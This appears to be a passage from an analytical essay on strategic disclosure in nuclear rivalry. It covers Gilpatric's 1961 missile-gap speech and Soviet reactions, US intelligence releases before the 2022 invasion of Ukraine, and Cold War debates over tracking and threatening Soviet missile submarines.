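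In the island example, suppose Arden has paraded its missiles and thinks there is an even chance that Borland's leaders believed the display. Borland's defence minister then calls the parade a circus. There was a 90% chance he would say this whether or not his government believed the display, so Arden has no reason to change its estimate.

Then Borland sends its landing craft away for repairs. Arden thinks the chance of Borland doing this is 0.6 if it believed the display and 0.2 if it did not. The chance that Borland believed it therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. But if the navy had scheduled the repairs in the spring, Arden would learn no more from them than it did from the minister's insult.

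### Malinovsky's reply

Soviet leaders certainly heard about Gilpatric's speech, which he gave on 21 October 1961, during the 22nd congress of the Soviet Communist Party in Moscow. According to Weapons and Warfare, once the details reached the congress, the Soviets moved the speech of their defence minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, forward to 23 October. Malinovsky dismissed Gilpatric's "petty speech" and declared, to stormy applause, "The threat does not frighten us!" He said American warheads were only 5 megatons, while Soviet ones went up to 100.

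The reply shows that Gilpatric had annoyed the Soviet leadership, but a defence minister would have said he was unafraid whether or not he believed the speech. The minister's choice of comparison is slightly more informative. In the passages that Weapons and Warfare quotes, he boasted about the size of Soviet bombs but did not claim that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. A government that knew it could no longer convincingly claim to have more missiles might do the same, although Khrushchev had already made giant bombs a theme of the congress.

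Malinovsky also told the congress that Soviet scientists had solved "the problem of destroying rockets in flight". This disclosure reached Kennedy within a day. In the CIA's *The President's Intelligence Checklist 24 October 1961* (1961), analysts wrote that they did not take the claim at face value because Malinovsky had "frequently substituted aspiration for realization". They still expected the Soviets to begin deploying missile defences in about 1963 to 1966. The claim had some basis, because a Soviet interceptor had destroyed a missile warhead in a test that March, but years of Soviet exaggeration had made it easy to discount.

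### Two changes that came too early

Khrushchev had opened the congress with a report on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. In it he made a concession by dropping his year-end deadline for a German peace treaty, which he had been using to press the Western powers over Berlin. He also made a threat, saying that the current series of Soviet nuclear tests would probably end by 31 October with a 50-megaton explosion. The White House (1961) responded to the news of the bomb the same day, saying that such a test could only serve "some unconfessed political purpose". The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) reported both of Khrushchev's announcements on 20 October.

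The speech cannot have caused either announcement. The bomb is the easier of the two to mistake for a reply to Gilpatric, because the Soviets exploded it on 30 October, nine days after he spoke. Khrushchev's announcement of the bomb may instead have prompted the speech. In the Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961*, Fred Kempe writes that Kennedy approved the speech after that announcement and meant it to reach Khrushchev at the congress.

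Khrushchev might have lifted the deadline because he already suspected that Washington had seen through his bluff. He remarked on 17 October that Kennedy had recently called the two sides' forces equal, so he had noticed that the president no longer spoke as if the United States were behind. But he had more obvious reasons to lift it. The Berlin Wall, which East Germany began to build on 13 August, had stopped the flight of refugees that had made Berlin urgent for him. Kennedy had announced large military preparations in July, and the American and Soviet foreign ministers had been talking since September.

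The CIA's analysts thought that Khrushchev wanted to make formal negotiations possible by removing the threat hanging over them, and that he was still confident of winning concessions. In London, The Spectator's *The Other Conference* (1961) credited the "firm line" that the West had taken in recent months. That article appeared on 20 October. If it had come out a week later, its readers might well have assumed that Gilpatric's speech was part of the explanation.

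The Soviet show of strength also began before October. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, Cabell (1961), then acting head of the CIA, reported that in recent weeks Moscow had been displaying its forces, adding to them and demonstrating its readiness to use them. Attributing later Soviet displays to the speech therefore requires showing that they went beyond what Cabell had already described.

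### The tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

On 27 October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing between East and West Berlin. The quarrel had begun over whether East German guards could check the papers of American officials. Soviet intelligence wrongly believed that General Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in the city, was about to storm the Wall. Khrushchev doubted that Kennedy was behind any such plan and contacted him. Both sides soon pulled back.

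Khrushchev's retreat from this confrontation is weak evidence that the speech worked, even though the Americans had used it to call his bluff only six days earlier. The speech had not stopped the Soviets from sending tanks, and he would probably have backed away without it, because he had good reason to avoid a battle beside a wall that had already solved his most pressing problem.

### What Khrushchev told his colleagues

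The best evidence of what Soviet leaders believed comes from records of the Presidium, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union. Timothy Naftali described some of these records at a JFK Library forum in 2011, eight years after they became available. Khrushchev told the Presidium that war was now possible and that the Americans were "going to play the game that we've been playing", by which he meant using military strength to frighten the other side into concessions.

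On another occasion he told the Presidium how the Soviet Union should respond. According to the Hudson Institute, he said to increase the pressure without letting the cup overflow, like a meniscus, the curved surface that lets a liquid stand slightly above the rim of a glass. Without a meniscus, he said, "we let the enemy live peacefully." The Hudson Institute dates the remark to 8 January 1961, before Kennedy took office, but the meeting took place in January 1962, about eleven weeks after Gilpatric's speech.

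These remarks are much stronger evidence than Malinovsky's, because Khrushchev was speaking to colleagues and had no foreign audience to impress. They suggest that his second-order belief had changed, and that he now thought the Americans knew they were ahead and would exploit it. They do not show that Gilpatric's speech caused the change, since Kennedy and McNamara were also publicly asserting American superiority by then. Kempe writes that the details in the speech stunned Khrushchev, but he cites no Soviet witness.

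Khrushchev also kept boasting. In December, as Time reported, he told a trade-union congress in Moscow that the Soviet Union had perfected 50- and 100-megaton bombs and could readily convert the rockets that had carried its cosmonauts into orbit to deliver them. He could still boast about the size of his bombs, even though Gilpatric had made it harder for him to boast about the number of his missiles.

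### Did exposure restrain him over Berlin?

Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief under Kennedy, later explained that the administration thought Khrushchev would "very probably bring the world dangerously close to war" if he went on assuming that the Americans believed in the missile gap. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, quote Hilsman and largely agree with him. They argue that many Soviet officials learned from the Berlin crisis that they could no longer sustain the myth of Soviet superiority, and that trying to profit from it was futile and dangerous.

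Bird and Bird credit the September intelligence estimate with exposing Khrushchev's deception as the Berlin crisis peaked, but the estimate was secret and could not restrain him until he learned of it.

Events after October fit the idea that Khrushchev had become more careful. He did not sign a peace treaty by the end of 1961, and he never signed one that threatened Western rights in Berlin. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, his deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, suggested putting pressure on Berlin, and Khrushchev sharply rejected the idea. But he had dropped the deadline for a treaty before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech at most helped discourage him from setting another.

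### Did it push him towards Cuba?

In May 1962 the Soviet leadership decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kahan and Long think the main purpose was to repair the strategic balance quickly. They cite others who shared this view, including Horelick and Rush, whose *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965) was an early study of the Soviet missile deception.

Kahan and Long begin by arguing that the exposure of the missile gap showed that American intelligence could count Soviet missiles and could probably also locate them. Because the missiles were few, slow to fire and unprotected, Soviet leaders began to fear that the United States was preparing to destroy them in a first strike. Malinovsky accused the Americans of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack", and Kennedy added to the worry in early 1962 by saying that the United States might in some circumstances have to use nuclear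 weapons first.

The Soviets could have answered with a crash programme of intercontinental missiles, but that would have been enormously expensive, and their existing model was clumsy. They already had plenty of shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba. The Cuban deployment was set to double the number of nuclear warheads Soviet ballistic missiles could deliver against the United States. Stewart Alsop pointed out in the 1962 article in the CIA's files that missiles from Cuba would also bypass the American warning radars, which faced north, and might catch the bombers on the ground.

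Kahan and Long cite as evidence McNamara's announcement in June 1962 of a strategy of attacking military targets and sparing cities, which they say made Soviet fears worse. It may have, but it could not have influenced the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba, which had already been made.

Naftali, who had Soviet records that Kahan and Long did not, reached a similar conclusion about Cuba. Khrushchev could no longer scare the Americans with the myth of the missile gap, so he decided to scare them by applying pressure all over the world, which Naftali believed led to the Cuban missile crisis. Naftali also found it odd that nobody in the administration had suggested telling Khrushchev privately that the bluff was over, since the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him. A private message would have spared Khrushchev some embarrassment in front of his party, but it could not have persuaded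 NATO governments.

There are several other explanations for Cuba, and most of them do not need the speech:

- **Protecting the island.** The United States had already backed one invasion, at the Bay of Pigs. Adzhubei (1962), in *Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington*, told the Soviet leadership that Kennedy had compared the Cuban revolution with the 1956 uprising in Hungary, which Soviet troops had crushed. Khrushchev, who was Adzhubei's father-in-law, could easily have read this as a warning that Kennedy claimed the same right in Cuba.
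- **Answering American missiles near the Soviet border.** *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* counts 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. It also dates Gilpatric's speech to October 1962, which would rule the speech out as a cause, but the year is wrong.
- **Contempt for Kennedy.** In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from the memoir of the Soviet defector Arkady Shevchenko, a colleague tells him that Khrushchev thought Kennedy a mere "boy". This is second-hand and Shevchenko published it more than twenty years later. If it is accurate, Khrushchev could have accepted every figure in the speech and still gambled that Kennedy would not fight.

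These motives can coexist. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* attributes two to Khrushchev, finding a quick fix for his growing inferiority and defending Cuba.

Khrushchev's own explanation does not settle the matter. The Cold War International History Project (2024) published a record of his conversation with the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962, in which he explained his motives. Historians seldom get a private account so close to the events, but Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles only two days earlier and needed to make the retreat look sensible. He could hardly claim to have repaired the nuclear balance, but he could claim to have protected Cuba, since Kennedy had promised not to invade it.

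The effect of the speech is also hard to separate from the effect of the weapons it described. The Soviet Union was behind whether or not Gilpatric said so, and the American build-up was widening the gap. Kennedy had tripled the rate of Polaris submarine construction and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, and he kept to this programme after the missile gap disappeared. In November 1961 the administration settled on a force of 1,200 intercontinental missiles, which it later cut to 1,000. According to Weapons and Warfare, the November figure was half what the Air Force wanted but about 50 per cent more than Kennedy and McNamara thought justified. Soviet planners who heard that the United States was far ahead and then saw it keep building had reason to wonder why it wanted more missiles.

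### Why both may be true

The speech could have made Khrushchev more cautious over Berlin, because another threat was likely to fail once he thought the Americans had seen through his bluff. The same realization could later have made Cuba more attractive to him as a site for missiles near the United States, because he could no longer get the political benefits of a large missile force without having one.

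Khrushchev may also have postponed his demands over Berlin without giving them up. HistoryNet's interview about *Khrushchev's Cold War*, a history by Naftali and Aleksandr Fursenko, describes a plan to use the Cuban missiles in November 1962 to bargain over Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing. Alsop guessed something similar in 1962. Khrushchev's refusal to bring Berlin into the dispute in October counts somewhat against this, but by then the Americans had found the missiles and he was looking for a way out of the crisis.

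The speech probably did a little to restrain Khrushchev over Berlin in the winter of 1961, and rather more to encourage his decision the following spring to put missiles in Cuba. Neither effect is likely to have been decisive. An American official who reviewed the speech at the end of 1961 could reasonably have called it a success, but would have had to reconsider by October 1962. Reviews of a disclosure should therefore continue long after the immediate crisis.

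### The missiles that came later

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The first part of this build-up was already on its way before Gilpatric's speech humiliated the Soviets in 1961, so it was not a response to the speech. The American count of Soviet missiles in the autumn of 1962 roughly matched what analysts had forecast a month before he spoke. If that count was too high, as earlier ones had been, the Soviets were building more slowly than forecast.

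The growth in the later 1960s is harder to explain. Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library forum that the American decision to build 1,000 missiles may have spurred the Soviets to match it, though others think they would have done so anyway. Carl Kaysen, the White House aide, worried in 1961 that the planned American force was too large and might encourage a Soviet build-up. To judge how much the speech contributed, a historian would need Soviet plans and budgets from before and after October 1961, because a count of finished missiles doesn't show when or why leaders ordered them.

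### American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In late 2021 and early 2022 the Biden administration released intelligence about Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. The releases also showed how well American intelligence could follow Russian plans. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, writes that the administration wanted to deter the invasion or at least disrupt it, discredit the pretexts Russia might use, unite NATO behind Ukraine, and reassure NATO members near Russia.

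The administration published many of the warnings, so they reached Moscow. Russian leaders already knew the plans were real because they had made them. Like Khrushchev in 1961, they could learn that Washington knew something they had tried to hide. Russia still invaded on 24 February 2022.

The difference lies in what each rival was trying to do. Khrushchev's bluff was in trouble as soon as he realised that the Americans knew the truth, whereas an invasion can succeed even if everyone sees it coming. The warnings alone did not make invading much more damaging to the attacker, and the United States and its NATO allies had ruled out sending their own troops. In the island example, Arden could read Borland's invasion plan on the radio, but doing so would not put any more missiles in its caves.

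The warnings were more useful with allies, some of whom had doubted that an invasion was coming. They gave governments time to consider how they would help Ukraine. It is hard to judge how much this preparation contributed to NATO's later unity, because the invasion itself gave allies a much stronger reason to unite. The best evidence would be decisions that allied governments made before 24 February because of the intelligence, since their speeches afterwards prove little.

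When deterrence fails, officials may claim that their real aim was something else. That defence is fairer than usual in Biden's case. Jones reports that his early objectives were to help Ukraine defend itself and to strengthen and unify NATO, as well as to prevent the war. Such claims are much easier to check when an administration records and ranks its aims in advance.

The releases also did harm that may last for years. Jones points out that each declassified report identifies a person or organisation that the United States is spying on, which helps the adversary improve its security. He expects governments to keep using public disclosure in some crises, but not routinely. The invasion that the releases failed to deter proved their main warning right, so allies may be quicker to believe the next one.

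### Signs of failure

A disclosure can fail in several ways, some of which may not show for months. Most signs of failure could have another cause, which officials should check for before they blame the disclosure.

| Failure | Signs | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | The rival repeats its threats and keeps planning on its old estimates | It believes in the capability but doubts the will to use it |
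| Countermeasures | Repairs, new procedures or research aimed at the weakness the discloser revealed | The work began before the disclosure |
| Arms build-up | Orders and budgets rise above earlier plans | The armed forces are using the disclosure to get weapons they already wanted |
| Fear of a first strike | Higher alert levels, dispersed forces, or officers with new authority to fire | A scheduled exercise |
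| Humiliation | Criticism of the leader at home, then a risky move somewhere else | The leader had planned the move for other reasons |
| Alarm among allies | Requests for new guarantees, separate talks with the rival, or interest in acquiring nuclear weapons | An older quarrel over strategy or money |

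## Telling a rival that its own deterrent is safe

A disclosure that makes a rival fear a first strike can harm the state that made it, even if the rival believes it. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its nuclear missiles might fire them at that state because of a false alarm from a faulty radar. A state can therefore gain by convincing a rival that the rival's own deterrent is safe.

### Nine survivors or sixty-four

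Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival attacks each of them with two warheads. If each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, a missile has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving both, so 9 missiles survive on average. The country then buries its missiles in concrete, which cuts each warhead's chance of destroying its target to 0.2. A missile now has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of surviving both, so 64 survive on average. To get the number back down to 9, the attacker would need about eleven warheads for each missile, or 1,100 instead of 200.

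Suppose also that the country's leaders think 30 surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack, and that their radar shows warheads approaching. If they expect only 9 missiles to survive, they have a few minutes to choose between firing all 100 and losing most of them. If they expect 64 to survive, they can wait to find out whether the radar is right. The rival benefits too, because a false alarm is then less likely to lead to an attack on it.

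The leaders act on what they believe, so the concrete won't reassure them if they think the rival's warheads can still destroy the missiles. If they put the chance of losing each missile at 0.7 when it is really 0.2, they will expect 9 survivors and keep their missiles ready to fire. The rival could correct this mistake by revealing that its warheads are less accurate than the leaders fear, but few armed forces would want to admit that. The leaders would also have to believe that the rival knows its own limits, since a rival that overrates its accuracy might attack anyway.

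Reassurance also has drawbacks. An enemy that no longer fears losing its missiles may take more risks in ordinary disputes, and the state that reassured it has given up a way to pressure it.

### What McNamara told the public

In 1962 the hundred or so Soviet intercontinental missiles were much closer to the vulnerable force in the example than to the buried one.

That June, McNamara had told graduates at the University of Michigan that if a major attack on NATO led to nuclear war, the main aim should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population" (*McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, 1962). He said the United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society later, which would give Moscow a strong reason to spare American cities.

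McNamara was describing retaliation, but a plan to destroy missiles works best before they are launched. People in both the Soviet Union and the United States asked whether he was really describing a first strike. He had also warned in the speech that a small, vulnerable European nuclear force would invite a pre-emptive attack, and a Soviet officer could easily have applied this warning to his own country's missiles. The speech caused an uproar, and McNamara soon played down the idea of sparing cities.

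In an interview that the *Saturday Evening Post* published that December, Alsop raised the first-strike interpretation with McNamara, who answered that he had meant "exactly the opposite". He said that American forces could survive any attack, so the United States was under no pressure to strike first, and that any nuclear war would do terrible harm.

Earlier in the interview, Alsop had asked about the day when the Soviets would have a secure retaliatory force too. McNamara's answer was mainly about how the Soviets would use their missiles, rather than about false alarms. He said that if the Soviets attacked now, the American response would leave them unable to strike again, so they would probably use everything at once, against cities as well as military targets. If they had missiles that could survive, both sides could hold some back and keep to military targets. There might then be "a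 more stable 'balance of terror'". Alsop summed up McNamara's attitude to a secure Soviet force as "the sooner, the better".

This statement was remarkable for an American defense secretary, but it gave Soviet leaders little comfort about 1962. McNamara had explained why the United States did not need to strike first, but it might still have been able to. Alsop gave them a better reason for confidence when he pointed out that a surviving tenth of the Soviet force could still ruin the major Western cities. If he was right, the 9 survivors in the example would be enough to deter an attack, but Soviet leaders could not be sure that every American president would agree.

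By September 1967 McNamara was describing nuclear strategy in terms that could apply to both sides. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967), delivered in San Francisco, he defined "assured destruction" as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor even after a surprise first strike, and "first-strike capability" as the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. If both countries have assured destruction, neither can have a first-strike capability.

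McNamara also gave detailed figures on American strength. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of these could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He said the Soviet Union could not acquire a first-strike capability, and he did not think it was seriously trying to. A Soviet planner would have wanted to know how many of the 2,200 weapons could destroy a buried missile, which is different from how many cities they could destroy.

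McNamara made all three statements in public, to graduates, magazine readers and an audience in San Francisco. Soviet officials could read them but could also suspect that he was really addressing NATO allies, Congress or his critics in the Air Force. The statements show what he was willing to let Moscow hear, but not whether any American official gave a Soviet official the same assurance in private, where the Soviets could have asked questions.

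### The secret hunt for submarines

A missile submarine is protected by being hard to find, not by concrete, so its safety depends heavily on whether the enemy has a secret way of finding it. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea with ten missiles each. If the enemy has an even chance of sinking each one, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand. If instead there is an even chance that the enemy has a method for finding and sinking all of them, and otherwise it can sink none, the chance of losing all ten is one in two. The second case is much more frightening, even though an average of 50 missiles survive in both.

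The United States came close to having such a method. From the early 1960s its satellites could spot Soviet submarines getting ready for sea, and stations in Japan listened for their signals. Seabed microphones off northern Norway and between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom then tracked them as they headed out. American attack submarines used this information to find the missile submarines and trail them on patrol. The article *U.S. Submarines Keep Vigilant Watch on Soviet Strategic Missile Submarines* describes the trailing as highly sensitive.

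In March 1978, the American submarine *Batfish*, towing a 1,100-foot sonar array, intercepted a Soviet missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2001) describes what was probably the same operation, in which the Americans followed a missile submarine for fifty days without the Soviets noticing.

According to a book extract posted as *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war* (2015), the strategy depended on Soviet submarines remaining fairly noisy and patrolling in the open sea, and on their crews not knowing how often the Americans followed them. If the Soviets had found out, they could have built quieter submarines or stopped patrolling in the open sea. Green and Long write that American leaders kept the tracking secret for this reason. The decision fits Green and Long's general theory, because the capability was very valuable and the Soviets could have countered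 it.

The secrecy also made Soviet leaders calmer for the time being. Their mistaken belief was the opposite of the one in the concrete example. They thought their submarines were safe, so they had no reason to fire early, even though many of the submarines might not have survived the first hours of a war. But if they had discovered this during a crisis, they would have had to decide within days or hours whether to use the missiles while they still could.

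The Soviets instead learned from John Walker's spy ring that the United States could track their submarines. Green and Long say that the betrayal proved American fears correct, and that the United States took years to regain even some of that ability. Cote (2003) writes in *The Third Battle*, a history published by the Naval War College, that the American advantage remained largely intact until the mid-1980s, when the first truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines entered service. These accounts disagree somewhat about how much the Americans lost and when. Part of the reason may be that a navy can take many years to replace its submarines, even after it knows what is wrong with them.

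StrategyPage says that American experts had publicly claimed that US submarines were far superior, and that the Soviets thought the experts were exaggerating until spies confirmed the claim. If so, stolen documents convinced the Soviet navy of something it had doubted when Americans said it openly. But StrategyPage gives no source, and it dates the Soviet discovery to the 1980s, while other evidence suggests that the Soviets had begun to worry well before then.

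### The Soviet retreat to home waters

Dismukes (2020), in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, argues that by 1973 the Soviets already knew from their own operations and their spies that Western submarines were quieter. Dismukes directed a group that studied the Soviet navy at the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute that worked for the US Navy. In 1973 the Soviet Union introduced the Delta I submarine. Its missiles had intercontinental range, so it could threaten the United States from waters near the Soviet Union, where the rest of the Soviet navy could protect it. Western analysts called these waters "bastions".

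A U.S. Naval Institute article (1985) listed the success of Western antisubmarine forces and the changing American nuclear threat as the two likely reasons for the new submarines and deployments. Holmes adds that staying near home suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence. The longer-range missiles must have been in development for years before 1973, so no single leak or American statement can explain the retreat.

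Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, more or less announced the new arrangement in a series of eleven articles in 1972 and 1973. The Soviet Union would hold the missile submarines in reserve during the first nuclear strikes, to deter further attacks and influence the peace. As Dismukes reads the articles, Gorshkov was telling the West that the Soviets expected an attack on the bastions and would defeat it.

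The Soviets meant this disclosure partly for the United States, but the US Navy missed it for years. Analysts working from published Soviet writings described the bastions from 1973 onwards, but naval intelligence ignored them, and some officers suspected that such writings were full of disinformation. The Navy accepted the idea only after a breakthrough in secret intelligence in 1980 and 1981. When Admiral Thomas Hayward, then head of the Navy, was first briefed on the bastions in August 1981, he could not believe the Soviets would use their fleet so defensively. American officers had trusted secret intelligence more than published sources, as the Soviets may have done with the claims about American submarines.

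### The denials, and what the Navy said instead

Before 1965, American officials said openly that in wartime they would attack Soviet missile submarines to limit damage to the United States. In February 1965, official strategy moved from limiting damage to assured destruction, which did not require sinking the submarines. The Carter administration later went further and denied any such plan in its annual statements to Congress on how weapons programmes affected arms control.

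*U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse 1986), a review for the Center for Naval Analyses, compares the wording of U.S. statements from year to year. (SSBNs are nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines.) In the statement for the 1980 budget year, the United States said it had a policy of "not developing an anti-SSBN capability". In the 1981 statement, it renounced only "a disarming first strike" against Soviet nuclear forces, including the submarines, and added that American leaders might have little confidence in their ability to carry one out.

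The second version was much weaker because a navy that had renounced a disarming first strike could still sink missile submarines one at a time during a conventional war. The Reagan administration kept the renunciation in its first statement but cut some of the words about American doubts. The statement for 1983 contained no denial, so a reader in Moscow could have seen the assurance weaken and disappear within four budget years.

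In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, Hayward's successor, stated outright in an article on the Navy's new Maritime Strategy that American forces would "wage an aggressive campaign against all Soviet submarines, including ballistic missile submarines". The campaign would begin while the war was still conventional. Watkins wanted to shift the nuclear balance in America's favour without using a nuclear weapon, so that the Soviets would see less to gain from escalation and more reason to end the war.

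Many observers thought Watkins had announced a radical change. To test this, Perse surveyed documents from 1970 to 1985, including congressional hearings, the defense secretary's annual reports, arms control statements and Congressional Budget Office reports. He looked for passages consistent with a plan to attack missile submarines and then considered what a Soviet analyst would probably have concluded from them.

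In 1976 Vice Admiral Daniel Murphy said that in wartime the Navy would be unable to tell attack submarines from missile submarines. A year later another admiral called all enemy submarines "fair game". In 1979 Hayward said the Soviets should understand that "in war there will be no sanctuaries for their forces." In 1980 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said that new American technology could put part of the Soviet submarine missile force at risk if the United States deployed enough of it. Hayward and Perry served in the administration that was issuing the denials.

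Perse even included a 1982 advertisement in which a computer company promoted its sonar processing with pictures of five Soviet submarines, four of them ballistic missile boats. He concluded that, given all this, the few denials were probably implausible, and that Watkins had only said explicitly what American officials had implied for years.

Perse was looking for threatening statements, so his review could not show how common they were among all American official statements about submarines. He also had no Soviet documents, and inferred what Soviet analysts thought from what they could have read. But his conclusion about the denials does not depend on the exact proportions, because a cautious planner in Moscow needed only a few such statements from senior admirals to discount a sentence in a report to Congress. Dismukes wrote the review's covering memorandum and later cited the review to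 show what the Soviets had reason to believe, so his article does not independently confirm its findings.

By then the Navy had little left to hide, because Walker's ring had told the Soviets about the tracking and the missile submarines had largely withdrawn to the bastions. Watkins revealed an intention but did not explain how his submarines would find their targets. The Navy was also advertising newer abilities. After Watkins visited an attack submarine under the Arctic ice in April 1985, a Navy official told the *New York Times* about "an effort... to make sure that the word got out". Green and Long's theory predicts more openness when a capability has substitutes and the rival may be unable to respond. In the 1980s the Navy was gaining substitutes, but the Soviets were also gaining quiet submarines, so the case fits the theory better in the 1960s than in the 1980s.

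### Why reassurance is harder to prove than strength

A state can prove that it has a weapon by using it once where its rival can watch, but to prove that it cannot find its rival's submarines, it would have to show that nothing in its arsenal can do so, including any secret equipment. It would also have the most reason to hide whichever method was most dangerous to them. The Soviets had already learned from Walker that the Americans could hide such an ability for years, which made later American assurances about submarines harder to believe.

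The Navy could not easily give up the ability to hunt missile submarines either. Sonar that detects an attack submarine also detects a missile submarine, and the Pentagon told Congress that there was no practical way to separate the two kinds of hunting. An effective promise to leave missile submarines alone would therefore have limited the defence of American convoys and aircraft carriers. A weapon lock is easier to share because a rival can copy it without the owner having to disarm.

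A promise about intentions can also expire. The Carter administration's clearest denial lapsed within three years, while Soviet submarines would be at sea for decades. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" about an opponent's capabilities and intentions. Soviet planners who followed the same rule would have given his reassurances almost no weight.

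The most convincing reassurance may come from steps the worried state takes itself, such as burying missiles or keeping submarines near home. Its rival can help by leaving those arrangements alone. The Soviets could have observed an American fleet staying out of their submarine bastions year after year, although the fleet could always have returned.

### The case for threatening the submarines

The 1980s strategy deliberately gave up this kind of reassurance. The U.S. Navy's *The Maritime Strategy Question and Answer Book*, which prepared officers to answer critics, gives the official defence of that choice. It cites Caspar Weinberger's testimony that Soviet knowledge of American abilities in this area helped discourage the Soviets from going to war. It adds that Soviet ships and submarines guarding the bastions could not attack the convoys carrying American troops and supplies to Europe.

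Dismukes finds the second argument hard to follow. The Soviet navy had been guarding the bastions for over a dozen years, and American intelligence had concluded in 1974 that attacking convoys was a secondary mission for it. Watkins was proposing to force the Soviets to do what they already planned to do. His threat might still have discouraged them from changing their minds later, but the Navy could not credit the strategy for every Soviet ship that stayed home.

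The main objection was that a Soviet government losing its submarines might decide "to use them rather than lose them", in the words of CIMSEC's interview with a retired rear admiral, *Mike McDevitt on the Strategic Studies Group and Connecting Strategy with Programming*. The Navy answered that the losses would be gradual and would not look like preparation for a first strike. It also argued that escalation would serve no useful purpose for the Soviets, and that they themselves planned to attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

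The point about gradual losses is only partly convincing. Sinking one submarine would not look like an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land. But each loss would shrink the missile reserve that Gorshkov wanted to keep until the end of the war, and Soviet leaders would have time to watch this happen. They might respond by negotiating, as the Navy hoped, or by firing before the reserve was gone. Nobody could know which, and the Navy's confidence rested on its own judgment of what would be useful to Moscow.

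The work of Brendan Green, who wrote with Long on clandestine capabilities, offers a broader argument for the threat. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a discussion of his book on the nuclear competition of the 1970s, summarises his view that a nuclear stalemate is much more fragile than most theorists assume. States may then have good reasons to seek an advantage, which can strengthen deterrence, help in crisis bargaining, reassure allies and strain an opponent's resources. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green argue that submarines and mobile missiles have been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". If they are right, a promise to leave Soviet forces alone would have given up something valuable.

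Two officials of the period thought the strategy had worked. Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, a former director of naval intelligence, said it "had a lot to do with helping end the Cold War", and John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, credited the Navy with a major role in winning it. Both had been deeply involved, and neither separated the effect of the threat to the submarines from that of the rest of the American build-up or of Soviet troubles at home.

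The US Navy's open threat to attack Soviet submarines is easier to defend as a peacetime disclosure than as a war plan. By 1986 the Soviets probably expected such attacks whatever Washington said, so a new denial would have done little to calm them. The threat may also have encouraged them to keep spending on defending the bastions, the waters where they protected their missile submarines. In a war, however, the Navy would have had to carry out the threat or abandon it, and carrying it out could have given the Soviets the reason to fire early that reassurance is meant to remove.

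Dismukes, who helped the Navy understand the bastions, now thinks it should avoid threatening Russian missile submarines in almost all circumstances. An American success might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons against American submarines, and he sees no clear objective that would justify the risk. Stefanick (2025) observes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the United States does not emphasise such threats in its public naval strategy today, although some recent statements have hinted at them. The US Navy also had only 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

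Stefanick expects Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least the next twenty years, largely because new sensors and underwater drones are easier to use near home than in distant waters. This home advantage would make the submarines safer even without an American promise. But a conventional war could endanger them by accident if American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines came too close to the missile submarines.

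Dismukes wants the United States to change its naval exercises along with its declaratory policy and its talks with the Russian military. He doubts that words would be enough while American submarines keep training in the Arctic, where the only possible targets for their under-ice torpedoes are Russian submarines.

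## Disclosing weaknesses and safety devices

To reassure Moscow that its submarines were safe, the US Navy would have had to prove that it could not find them. A government that admits a fault in its own forces can convince its rival more easily, because the rival will often be glad to believe it. But the rival may also exploit the fault.

### When an admission can help

Suppose Arden discovers that a single officer could fire any of its coastal missiles without orders, and that Borland's missiles have the same fault. An unauthorised shot from either side could start a war that neither government wants. If Arden tells Borland about the fault, Borland can repair its own missiles, which makes Arden safer too. The two governments might also agree not to treat a single missile as the start of an attack.

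An admission can also make a government's other statements more credible. Borland expects Arden to exaggerate, so it learns little when Arden calls its missiles reliable. But if Arden reports that a third of them failed their last inspection, and Borland's spies have already found the same thing, Borland has some reason to trust the next figure Arden gives. This works only if Borland can check at least some of what Arden admits. A dishonest government could admit several small faults so that its adversary will believe a large lie later.

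Whether admitting a fault invites attack depends largely on the kind of fault. Suppose Borland puts the chance that Arden's missiles would stop a landing at 0.3, then lowers it to 0.2 when Arden admits the failed inspections. Deterring Borland takes a chance of 0.25, so the admission has made an invasion look worthwhile. News that an officer could fire without orders doesn't lower Borland's estimate, and might make Borland more careful about approaching the coast.

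A rival can also use a weakness to apply pressure without attacking. Khrushchev did this with the missile gap, a weakness the Americans only imagined they had. An official should therefore be more willing to admit faults that endanger both sides than faults that would make an attack easier.

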